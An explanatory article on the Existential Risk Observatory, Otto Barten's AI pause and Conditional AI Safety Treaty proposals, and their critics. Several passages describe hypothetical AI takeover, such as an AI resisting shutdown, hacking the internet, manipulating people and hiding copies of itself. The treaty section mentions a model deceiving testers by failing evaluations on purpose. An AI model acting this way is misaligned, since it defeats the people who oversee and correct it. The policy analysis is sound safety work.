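# Ruben Dieleman and the Existential Risk Observatory on pausing AI and an international AI safety treaty

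## Ruben Dieleman and the Existential Risk Observatory

Ruben Dieleman has campaigned in the Netherlands with the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO), a small Amsterdam nonprofit, on the risk that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. ERO wants governments to stop companies from training ever more capable AI models. In 2023 it called for an immediate pause, and since November 2024 it has argued for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would halt unsafe training once public institutes judge the risk unacceptable.

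No article, interview, speech or forum post by Dieleman on a pause or a treaty has turned up, and his role at ERO and his dates there remain unconfirmed. The positions described below are therefore the organisation's. Most of them come from Otto Barten, ERO's founder and director, and it is unclear how far Dieleman shares each of them.

### The basic concepts

ERO takes its name from a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. An existential risk, in his definition as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry, is one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the plainest case, though a permanent worldwide tyranny would count too. ERO mostly talks about extinction. Its profile on a site for nonprofit jobs, Idealist's *Existential Risk Observatory*, cites the philosopher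 Toby Ord for a one-in-six chance of it in the next hundred years. (Ord gave that number for existential catastrophes of every kind and from every cause, AI being only one of them, and it is a considered guess rather than a measurement.)

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Before the first international summit on AI safety, the Blavatnik School of Government (2023) used the term for technology more advanced than any that then existed. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It’s Too Late*, a May 2024 TIME article, Barten called AGI the "real prize" that the industry had yet to win. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

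Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Alignment is the task of making a system pursue the goals or values that people intend. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment involves both, and van Heezik (2023) retold it in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* for the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer. Someone gives a superintelligent AI the job of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could turn into more paperclips. The AI has no malice, but its goal isn't what anyone intended, and people can no longer change it.

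### An organisation built to raise awareness

Barten, a physicist and sustainable energy engineer by training, had founded and sold a company for the smart charging of electric cars. Fleming (2024), in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late*, described him as so frightened by advanced AI that he quit his career to stop it from ever emerging. The Existential Risk Observatory gave a milder account of its beginnings in its introductory post, saying it was founded in May 2021 to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. The post included AI as one of several such risks and did not call for halting anything.

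ERO reasoned that most people never hear of existential risk because researchers understandably spend their time on research rather than on explaining it to the public. It expected wider awareness to bring talent and money into the field, lead to new institutes, and persuade governments to give the subject higher priority. Its target was at least 25% more articles mentioning existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by the end of March 2022. It planned to work through traditional media first, and to start in the Netherlands because its founders had contacts there.

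Some people in the field worried that such publicity would spread panic or passivity, or make extinction a partisan issue. ERO replied that it had looked at social media responses to earlier articles in papers such as The Guardian and The Economist and had found no significant harm of this kind. This is weak evidence, because readers who despair or lose interest are not the most likely to post about it.

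At first ERO funded itself. By November 2024, when Barten appealed online for donations, it had received what he called relatively modest sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations, and had about five months of money left. SFF says its own initial grant, about $2 million in 2019, came from another charity's programme that Jaan Tallinn had funded. Tallinn, an Estonian, co-founded Skype and later invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic.

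De Groene attacked this connection in November 2023. Van Heezik placed ERO in a growing network of think tanks and lobby groups funded by technology billionaires, many of them close to effective altruism, a movement that asks how a donor can do the most good. The article wrongly calls Barten a student and Tallinn a Finn, but its argument doesn't depend on those details. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, told the magazine that talk of superintelligence distracts from harm that AI already does, which suits companies that want to avoid regulation. Van Heezik added a commercial motive. Tallinn part-owns Anthropic, which competes on safety, so he could profit from public worry about AI safety. The article did not allege a conspiracy and described the billionaires as rivals.

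Dobbe's complaint fits ERO poorly. His example was the British government, which he thought made a show of concern about safety while letting companies do what they wanted. ERO, by contrast, asks for a drastic rule. A halt to frontier training would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, and Tallinn would presumably lose money. The commercial point is harder to dismiss, because an awareness group can raise the alarm, which helps a company with a reputation for safety, without ever getting its treaty.

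### From awareness to policy

Barten's 2024 appeal also explains why a group founded to inform people had begun drafting policy. According to ERO's own surveys, only around 15% of Americans were aware of AI as an existential risk, and Barten considered this a major reason why laws against the risk fail. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" he wrote. On this view, legislation follows public opinion, so the same article can warn readers and then tell them what to ask of their government. ERO published its treaty proposal this way, in TIME, on the day of the appeal. It was the group's fourth piece there, alongside about 20 other media items in two years.

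His example of a failed law was SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The example fits the theory poorly, because enough legislators had evidently seen the problem to pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy lobbying from the industry, and low public awareness may have made the veto easier.

Barten argued that ERO was the right group for policy work because it could research the treaty and also take the results directly to members of parliament and leading journalists. He estimated that a paper on the best form for the treaty would cost about $18,000, a public event $20,000, and roughly two articles in leading media with ten supporting ones $35,000. These sums are small for an organisation that hopes to change international law, but ERO had five months of funding left and could not spare them.

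Barten has since announced a project with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, to find out where researchers agree and disagree on how AI would come to threaten humanity. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!* page, a talk that drew 119 people covered such scenarios, from a sudden takeover by a fast-improving AI to a gradual loss of human influence. ERO is also sorting possible international AI agreements into types. The two projects are related because an agreement designed to prevent a sudden takeover might do little about a gradual one. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an ERO internship in AI policy research in September 2026.

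### Debates for politicians

Besides articles, ERO's main way of reaching politicians has been public debates. It brings well-known researchers on stage with journalists and politicians or civil servants, so the researchers can propose policy to people who can write about it or act on it.

One such evening took place at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debating centre in Amsterdam. The programme, Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, opened with a remote talk by Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI safety company Conjecture. The panelists were Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, then a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, Mark Brakel of FLI and Joep Meindertsma, founder of the protest movement PauseAI. Before the event, parliament had unanimously accepted a motion in which Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked the government to see how it could encourage new research on AI safety,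 for instance through NWO, the national research council. She presented this as a question of alignment, of developing AI in accordance with human norms and values. The motion fell far short of a pause, but it was very much what ERO had hoped for in 2021.

The larger debates took place around the international AI summits. The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and ERO and Conjecture held two debates in the weeks before. At the first debate, on 10 October at Conway Hall in London, ERO asked what the summit's best and worst outcomes would be for existential risk. The speakers were Leahy, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Sir Robert Buckland, a Conservative MP and former justice secretary, and Tallinn was among the panellists. London Futurists, a discussion group that supported the event, promised the audience recommendations for the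 summit. It is unclear what Buckland recommended, because *Sir Robert Buckland Speech* (Buckland, 2023) contains the organisers' announcement instead of his own words.

Barten, posting as Otto, reported that over 250 people had come to the London evening. He complained that society would have no say at a summit with only 150 invited guests. The second debate took place on 31 October, the day before the summit, at Wilton Hall, just outside Bletchley Park. The main speaker was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and a prominent voice on AI risk. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* page, the panel included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ron Roozendaal, a senior official for digitalisation at the Dutch interior ministry. London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* announcement also promised summit participants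 in the audience. Afterwards the Existential Risk Observatory invited policy makers and academics to drinks in The Hague, which 32 people attended. Barten was to explain the summit's results there, and Risto Uuk of FLI was to explain the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) moved its debate online for the Seoul summit. For the event on 21 May 2024, it announced Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, as opening speaker and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as keynote speaker. Donelan was the most senior politician on any of these programmes. Her presence was hardly an endorsement of a pause, since van Heezik reported that after Bletchley she had defended her government's light touch as a balance between safety and innovation. ERO's page *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio* lists Bengio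 again for the Paris event, around the AI Action Summit of February 2025, with journalists from TIME and The Economist and Emma Verhoeff, who led the new technologies team in the Dutch foreign ministry's security policy department.

Barten claimed in 2024 that the events had helped shift the summits' narratives towards concern for existential risk. The evidence for this is weak. Then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did speak about extinction from AI shortly before Bletchley, but van Heezik traces that to a much larger lobby and to a statement that hundreds of scientists and executives had signed in May. By the Paris summit, ERO was complaining in its own invitation that AI safety remained relatively unaddressed there. The debates did give researchers a hearing from ministers and civil servants, a more modest achievement but a real one for a group of this size.

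Tallinn was on the programme of all four summit debates. The speaker notes for Seoul and Paris mention his investments in DeepMind and Anthropic but not his link to ERO's funding. Given De Groene's criticism, ERO should have included that link.

### ERO and PauseAI

ERO and PauseAI are separate organisations, though they are easily confused because ERO has called for a pause and Meindertsma appears at its events. Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, started PauseAI as a protest movement. It has its own Dutch foundation, which dates from 13 February 2024 according to PauseAI's *Legal Information* page. When Barten and Meindertsma jointly argued for a pause in 2023, Barten's byline described ERO as a nonprofit that informs the public debate, and Meindertsma's described PauseAI as a movement campaigning for an AI pause.

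The difference is clearest at the summits. While ERO booked halls and invited officials, PauseAI protested outside Bletchley Park. PauseAI says it later coordinated protests in thirteen countries ahead of the Seoul summit and held its biggest protest up to that point in June 2025, at Google DeepMind's London office.

Meindertsma also describes the danger somewhat differently. He told van Heezik that he prefers to speak of catastrophic risks, a wider category than existential ones. His greatest worry was people using AI to hack the systems on which food supplies and jobs depend, which would not require superintelligence. He had made a similar choice in a June 2023 Dutch petition calling on politicians to take control of AI. His first draft put more emphasis on existential risk, but he shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and privacy because he expected more people to sign. The digital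 rights group Bits of Freedom and the research institute Waag Futurelab still refused, because Dutch groups of that kind had such a strong distaste for the subject of existential risk.

The two organisations do help each other. Pakhuis de Zwijger's *PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma* announced an evening, hosted by ERO, at which Meindertsma advised people on turning their worries into activism. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, joined the Seoul panel. Barten also announced that the two organisations had released TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how close AI systems are to being able to take over.

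## The case for pausing frontier AI

Barten was considering a halt before ERO existed. In his November 2020 post *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, he asked whether humanity should put off AGI until its risks had fallen below a certain level, and he favoured taking this precautionary policy to politicians. In July 2023 he and Meindertsma argued for a pause in the TIME article *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*. Four months earlier, FLI had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to enforce the pause, and they set no end date.

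### The 2023 argument

The argument starts from human-level AI. AI research is a cognitive task, so such an AI could do it too and build a better AI, which could build a better one still. Barten and Meindertsma wrote that this loop had "no scientifically established limits" and could end in superintelligence, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The loop may still have an unknown limit. Each improvement might need more chips or longer experiments than the last, which would slow progress. They didn't discuss this possibility, but the rest of their argument only needs AI to end up far ahead of people. That could also happen slowly, though people would have more time to react.

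They then argued that people could not stop a superintelligence. It could hack large parts of the internet and run on the hardware there. It could take over social media and persuade people of almost anything, or pay them with money it had earned or stolen. As in Bostrom's paperclip story, it could wipe out humanity without wanting anyone dead, just as people have driven many animal species to extinction by producing food and growing their economies.

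The leading AI companies hoped to prevent this through alignment. According to Barten and Meindertsma, the companies did not expect to be able to control a superintelligence, so they wanted to make it act on human values of its own accord. This plan has no fallback if alignment fails, and Barten and Meindertsma thought alignment would fail for a technical reason and a more fundamental one.

The technical reason for a pause was that nobody could make even existing neural networks reliably do what people wanted. A model trained on limited data sometimes pursues the wrong goal once people use it in the real world, which researchers call inner misalignment. OpenAI itself had called aligning superintelligence an "open research question". Barten told Fleming in 2024 that alignment was making some progress, but much less than AI capabilities were. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),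 which helped found the field, took the same view on its website in August 2026. It wrote that technical progress on safety, alignment and control "has failed to keep up", and that people do not understand the inner workings of present systems well enough to steer them robustly. This is MIRI's judgement; it campaigns on extinction risk and gave no measurements there. Progress in alignment is also hard to compare with progress in capabilities, because researchers have many tests of what AI can do but no agreed scale for how well it is aligned.

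The more fundamental reason was that people do not agree on values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a textile worker in Bangladesh may want completely different things from a superintelligence. Barten added in May 2024 that if developers chose an academic theory such as utilitarianism, most people might soon discover that they disagreed with it, and by then nobody could stop the AI. If the AI instead followed people's actual wishes, someone would have to combine billions of conflicting ones, and a few politicians or chief executives might end up deciding for everybody. He told Fleming that he was somewhat less pessimistic about combining individual preferences, as elections do, but even this would require decisions about how to count children and animals.

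This objection is strongest against an AI that acts on its own worldwide. If people could still correct the AI, they could also correct a poor choice of values. The dispute over values therefore adds most to the case for a pause if Barten and Meindertsma were right that the companies could not keep control.

In their view, competition made all of this worse. OpenAI had tested and adjusted GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it with a detailed safety report. A few months later Google, in a panic, released its rival PaLM 2 without mentioning similar tests. This is weak evidence, since Google may have run tests it did not describe. The response to FLI's letter is stronger evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that no leading lab joined the pause. Companies that feared being overtaken had little reason to stop alone,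 which is why Barten and Meindertsma turned to governments.

They also quoted Tallinn, who said he had met nobody in the labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" with a next-generation model below 1%. This is hearsay, and Tallinn's money has helped to fund ERO. Companies have since trained several generations of models without such a catastrophe, but that does little to refute the estimate. If each of five generations had carried a 1% risk, humanity would have had about a 95% chance of surviving all five.

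The last premise was that the first attempt has to succeed. People usually make technology safe by trial and error, which works because they can try again after a mistake. Barten and Meindertsma thought the first uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody to make a second attempt. Given these premises, they thought the only options were to pause AI at a safe level or to continue indefinitely and bet everyone's lives on the labs solving alignment.

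### Why one friendly AI may not be enough

A month later, Barten argued in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that even successful alignment would not remove the danger, because people are only safe if nobody can ever build a powerful unaligned AI. Even if one company built a safe superintelligence, another company or a careless hobbyist could still build a dangerous one. He repeated the point more briefly in TIME in November 2024, when he proposed the treaty.

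Some researchers proposed solving this with a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence would do something drastic to prevent any rival. The standard example was melting every graphics processor in the world, since AI runs on these chips. Barten observed that none of the leading labs seemed to be planning such an act. They and their governments were relying on regulation to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

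His main argument for a pause was that if governments must in any case keep advanced AI from almost everyone, they could use the same rules to keep it from everyone, including the leading labs. A ban kept in place for as long as necessary would prevent a takeover even if nobody ever solved alignment. The one alternative he allowed for was that friendly AIs would defend people against hostile ones, but he expected attackers to have the advantage.

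A reader objected that an aligned AGI could help people find and stop dangerous ones, which would surely make the world a lot safer even if some risk remained. Barten replied that only a state could legally use an AI to stop other people from building AI, and only if regulation was already in place. Under those conditions, he thought the idea was realistic and agreed that it might reduce the risk somewhat. This was a concession, because his post's summary said that aligning an AGI "would not reduce existential risk". The concession does not undermine his case for regulation, but regulation has the same weakness he found in alignment, since it must also work everywhere and permanently. Barten admitted that every solution he knew of looked difficult.

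Dieleman appears in this post only in the acknowledgements, where Barten thanked him and five others for helpful conversations, comments or feedback, and added that they did not necessarily share the views in it. Dieleman evidently took part in ERO's discussions of the argument, but it is unknown whether he accepted it.

### What the pause would have banned

Barten and Meindertsma asked governments to prohibit the training of any AI model "with capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. Nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, so regulators would limit the computation used to train it. They usually express such a limit, called a compute threshold, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. Barten and Meindertsma gave no figure for the threshold.

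They said that regulators should lower the limit over time as algorithms improve. If GPT-4 took an amount of computation C and better methods later made training k times as efficient, a developer could match GPT-4 with C/k, so the limit would have to fall to C/k. If efficiency doubled every year, the limit would be an eighth of C after three years and about a thousandth after ten. In their proposal, they had been confident of enforcement because only large AI companies and data centres could train such models, but much smaller organisations would eventually be able to reach the lowered limit.

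The pause was to begin in the United States and the United Kingdom, which had the leading labs and could act at very short notice. Rivalry between countries would later make international law necessary, with an international AI agency to help. Barten and Meindertsma suggested that governments sign a treaty at the British summit that autumn, and warned against leaving out China. In the longer term, they wanted manufacturers to ensure that new consumer devices could not take part in large-scale training, and authorities to closely monitor all hardware that could. They acknowledged that these hardware controls needed much more research.

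Companies could go beyond GPT-4 once the authorities were convinced that training and deploying a particular model would not risk an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover. The authorities would also have to consider indirect effects, such as whether the model made open-source development easier, since that is hard to control. If a model did carry such a risk, researchers would first have to solve the technical problem of alignment "decisively" and deal with conflicting values, unforeseen side effects and many other issues. It is hard to imagine anyone doing this soon, so the pause would be close to a permanent ban on the most dangerous systems.

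In hindsight, a limit at GPT-4 was very cautious. Companies have since gone far beyond it, and in November 2024 Barten himself wrote in TIME that all current AI was far below the level at which people would lose control. Nobody could have been sure of that in July 2023, and a precautionary rule is supposed to leave a margin. But with a margin this wide, the world would have gone without the benefits of every model in between.

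### The move to "near-takeover levels"

By May 2024, Barten was instead arguing that governments should firmly require labs to pause when AI reached "near-takeover levels", unless someone had found a satisfactory way to align it by then. He didn't mention the GPT-4 limit. His reasoning was much the same as before, though he acknowledged more openly that a pause would delay cures for disease and a great deal of economic growth.

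The change reversed the burden of proof. The 2023 plan stopped training beyond GPT-4 until a developer convinced the authorities that a model was safe, whereas the new one let training continue until someone found that AI had become too dangerous. This made the proposal much less burdensome in the short term but more dependent on good warning. Swoboda and colleagues doubted that such warning would come, because frontier models had already shown abilities that were hard to predict, their developers understood little of how they worked, and firms under competitive pressure had a reason to play down the risks. Barten accepted part of this a few months later, when he told Fleming that nobody was likely to know exactly where people would lose control, and that the limit would need a large safety margin.

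In the meantime, Barten wanted governments to adopt what he called relatively easy measures:

- licences for AI developers
- evaluations of their models
- tracking of AI hardware
- wider legal liability for AI labs
- a ban on training with copyrighted material

An international AI agency would supervise them. He also asked governments to officially acknowledge the existential risk, set up AI safety institutes and publish their strategies for AGI. Scientists were to report regularly on where they agreed and disagreed, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Several of these measures would give governments the information they needed to order a halt to a training run, though none would stop one by itself.

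### Would people really lose?

In the TIME article, Barten and Meindertsma compared a conflict with superintelligence to a chess game against the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, in which you can't predict his moves but can predict that you will lose. When Barten reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called this a bad analogy. The commenter argued that we know Carlsen would win because he has a long record of winning, but there is no record of wars between people and AI. Chess also gives both sides equal pieces, whereas the commenter thought people would start with great advantages over an AI. As examples of unequal contests, the commenter said they could easily beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, if it started without its queen, and that a bear could beat them in a cage despite their PhD. The commenter concluded that anyone who expects the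 AI to win has to prove it.

One respondent quoted earlier writing in which the critic had accepted that the real world, unlike chess, has secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. The respondent added that an AI has taken in nearly all the world's information and thinks so fast that people would be like plants or rocks to it. The respondent also asked what could count as proof, short of an actual global catastrophe.

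The critic was right about the analogy, which explains how someone can foresee a defeat without foreseeing the moves but gives no reason to expect the defeat. But the question about proof is also a good one, because governments can't act in time if they must wait for proof.

People have some fairly concrete advantages over an AI. Swoboda and colleagues discussed other researchers' argument that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the entire economy. They also discussed the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. They answered that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people and hide copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, since an AI far better than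 people at planning and persuasion will probably get around their plans. But we can conclude little from that about an AI that is only somewhat better than people, or better at some things and worse at others. Control of the power supply could well decide the outcome against such an AI, and it might be the kind that people face first.

Even a 1% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify considerable sacrifices. The case for a pause therefore doesn't require certainty that we will lose. Barten and Meindertsma's article would have been stronger if they had argued this way instead of asserting "we lose," which no one knows to be true.

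### Extinction and present harms

Many critics object less to the premises than to the attention they receive. Dobbe, who complained that talk of superintelligence distracts from existing harm, also told van Heezik that there was no scientific evidence for the high estimates of extinction risk that AI developers give in surveys. He distrusted alignment because safety depends on how and where people use a thing, and said there is no such thing as a safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer. He and ERO both doubt that companies can build safety into the machine.

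Most of the other critics addressed the wider movement, not ERO. Two of them were responding to FLI's letter, which came out before Barten and Meindertsma's article. DAIR, a research institute that studies the harms of AI, published a statement by researchers who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it, so regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, likewise said the letter distracted from the regulation needed "in the here and now".

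Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give the fullest version in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems. They criticise effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They object that longtermists multiply a speculative probability by a practically infinite number of future people, so no present harm can ever matter as much. The probabilities are personal judgements taken from polls of experts, although the arithmetic makes them look like data. They also object to treating AGI as inevitable, because that removes the question of what AI people want.

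Parts of this criticism fit ERO poorly. ERO treats building AGI as a choice, since it asks governments not to do it. Its case also doesn't depend on future generations, because the 80 million expected deaths above are all of people alive today. The criticism of the probabilities does apply, because the 1% in that calculation is also a guess.

Meindertsma gave two replies in van Heezik's article. He said that people who worry about extinction are also alert to other dangers. And he asked how much the lack of scientific evidence matters when the risk is so serious, saying it was enough for him that the scenarios were conceivable. That is a fair reason for research and precaution, but a weak one for stopping an entire industry without at least some idea of how likely the scenarios are.

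Critics who make the distraction objection say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. Swoboda and colleagues examined whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Governor Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed the Californian bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the objection implies. They concluded that the objection was largely unsupported, but accepted that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk are real. Uuk, a co-author, works for FLI, the main target of the objection, and spoke at ERO's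 drinks in The Hague, so the paper isn't the work of outsiders. Its examples are public and easy to check, however. The veto is particularly hard to square with Dobbe's view, because companies using extinction as a shield against regulation would have had little reason to lobby so hard against a bill about catastrophe.

Experimental evidence also counts against the idea that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to the University of Zurich, where Gilardi works, people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. The experiment doesn't show where governments and donors put their time and money, which was at least half of Dobbe's complaint.

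ERO's record on present harms is mixed. Barten told Fleming that effects such as inequality are more temporary than existential ones, and that democracies can in principle deal with them, for instance by voting for redistribution. He therefore ranks present harms lower, as Loi and colleagues would expect. Yet the measures he proposed in May 2024 would also help people whom AI already affects. He wanted to keep copyrighted work out of training, which would address the DAIR statement's complaint of massive data theft, and to make the labs liable for more of the damage they cause.

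## How the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would work

In May 2024, Barten wrote in TIME that governments should stop AI labs when their systems came close to being able to take over. He didn't say who would judge when that point had been reached, and he mentioned a treaty only as one possible means of enforcement. In November, again in TIME, he made a treaty central to the plan and proposed that public testing institutes make that judgement.

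### Sign early, stop later

The treaty builds on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if testers find a specified dangerous capability. Barten took the idea from a 2024 policy paper in the journal Science by Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and many others. In Barten's version, states commit to stopping any training on their territory that might be unsafe if AI gets "too close to loss of control". The signatories would include at least the United States and China.

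Barten made the promise conditional partly for political reasons. PauseAI had proposed a treaty to pause development worldwide, which he noted many people found hard to accept while AGI might still be far off and AI could do a lot of good. But he also thought that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training, so he wanted the rules in place beforehand.

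A sudden breakthrough would also be a problem for the treaty. One reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. If AI can go from harmless to uncontrollable in a single training run, testers may find nothing alarming until it is too late. The treaty works best if capabilities grow fairly steadily, or if states stop well short of the danger. Barten's phrase "too close" allows for such a margin but leaves its size undefined.

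He left that question to the AI safety institutes (AISIs), public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. He argued that they already knew how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, were independent of the mostly private labs. But their governments could still influence them. An American institute that called for a halt would be stopping its own country's companies while trusting a Chinese institute to do the same, and both governments would have reason to pressure their institutes.

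The institutes were also further from this role than Barten's article suggested. He listed China among the countries that had one, but Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) acknowledged in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work. The American and British institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but developers' cooperation with them was often voluntary. The treaty would make the institutes regulators whose findings could stop a company.

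Another reader called it clickbait to announce a solution and then leave its crucial details to the institutes. Barten replied that the headline was TIME's, and changed it for the repost. He still believed there was a solution, but said ERO was only outlining it and others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause. That is reasonable, since lawmakers often leave technical limits to a specialised agency. But the agency needs some way to decide when to pause, and Barten expected that to remain difficult.

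Barten expected the treaty to leave most AI unaffected, including existing models and narrow systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling or finding new medicines. Labs could also build more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, "say, 0.002% per year".

### From a compute threshold to a halt

The paper ERO published in March 2025 turned this outline into a list of provisions, which would ideally apply to public and private developers and to civilian and military models. Scholefield and colleagues also widened the grounds for a halt beyond loss of control to include other malfunctions and malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Barten said that they had left out systemic risks such as mass unemployment and gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence.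 The treaty therefore doesn't cover one of the routes to catastrophe that ERO discusses, though ERO might address these risks in a later proposal.

Oversight would begin at a compute threshold. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but regulators can measure it, and it depends on chips from a few suppliers. The AISIs would set the threshold, revise it over time and decide how to count computation. Scholefield and colleagues did not propose a figure. The proposals they reviewed ranged from 10²¹ FLOP, suggested by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and his co-author Akash Wasil, to PauseAI's 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times as much. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, while SB-1047 and an executive order by President Biden used 10²⁶. A low threshold is less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it gives the institutes many more models to inspect.

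Several of those proposals would exempt one international laboratory from the limit that applies to everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues rejected any such exemption, so an international laboratory would face the same audits and possible halt as any other.

Above the threshold, AISIs or other public bodies would audit the models. They would run evaluations, which test for particular capabilities, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The audits would take place during development, at intervals the AISIs approved, because a model can become dangerous before its release. The testers would need access to the model's internals. The fullest access includes the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), its internal activity and permission to train it further.

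AISIs could also demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit. In the short term, a developer might use test results to argue that its model lacks some dangerous capability. Researchers hope to eventually use mathematical proofs.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced an arrangement that resembles parts of the treaty. The company plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations to check safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That could give outsiders much of the information the treaty's auditors would want. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the evaluators' listed duties don't include stopping a training run.

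The audits are the weakest part of the design, because the science behind them is immature. Scholefield and colleagues admitted that rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly and that nobody can foresee every way in which AI might cause harm. The British institute had itself said that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom they cited, pointed out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since it might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He wanted tests that would convince politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make one with a model's help. In tests for loss of control, even failing may not show that a model is safe, because a model that can deceive its testers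 could fail on purpose.

The provisions are ambiguous about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. They require the AISIs to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a developer without good evidence has to stop. But they also direct states to pause development if the AISIs determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that training may go on until someone shows the danger. In most hard cases, the AISIs will be unable to establish either. A final treaty text would have to settle which rule applies then, and that would decide whether the treaty works more like ERO's 2023 pause or its 2024 proposal.

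The remaining checks concern companies more than models. Accredited private firms could audit a developer's security, because a thief who stole a model could strip out its safety filters. They would also audit its governance, including its plans for managing risk and its "safety culture". The term comes from the nuclear industry, where international inspectors interview staff about their attitudes to safety as well as reading documents. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to verify who their customers are, as banks do, and report how much computation each customer uses. These reports would help an authority spot a large training run that no developer had declared. A company could pass all these checks and still build a dangerous model, but they are much easier to introduce than checks on models, and Scholefield and colleagues thought governments could start on them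 before there was a treaty.

ERO's three proposals differ most in what triggers a halt:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barten and Meindertsma, July 2023 | A planned model is likely to exceed GPT-4 | National regulators | The US and UK first, other countries later | Models up to GPT-4's level, and others that regulators are convinced are safe |
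| Barten in TIME, November 2024 | AI gets too close to loss of control | AISIs | Potentially unsafe training in signatory states, at least the US and China | Existing AI, narrow AI, and general AI with a risk below about 0.002% a year |
| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | AISIs find an unacceptable risk in a model above the compute threshold | AISIs, with states enforcing the halt | Public and private, civilian and military models | Models below the threshold, and those above it that satisfy the auditors |

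### What a risk of 0.002% means

Barten described 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000, as the safety threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors. As an example of a limit in another industry, Scholefield and colleagues cited an American goal that is five times as high, less than 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage (severe damage to a reactor's fuel).

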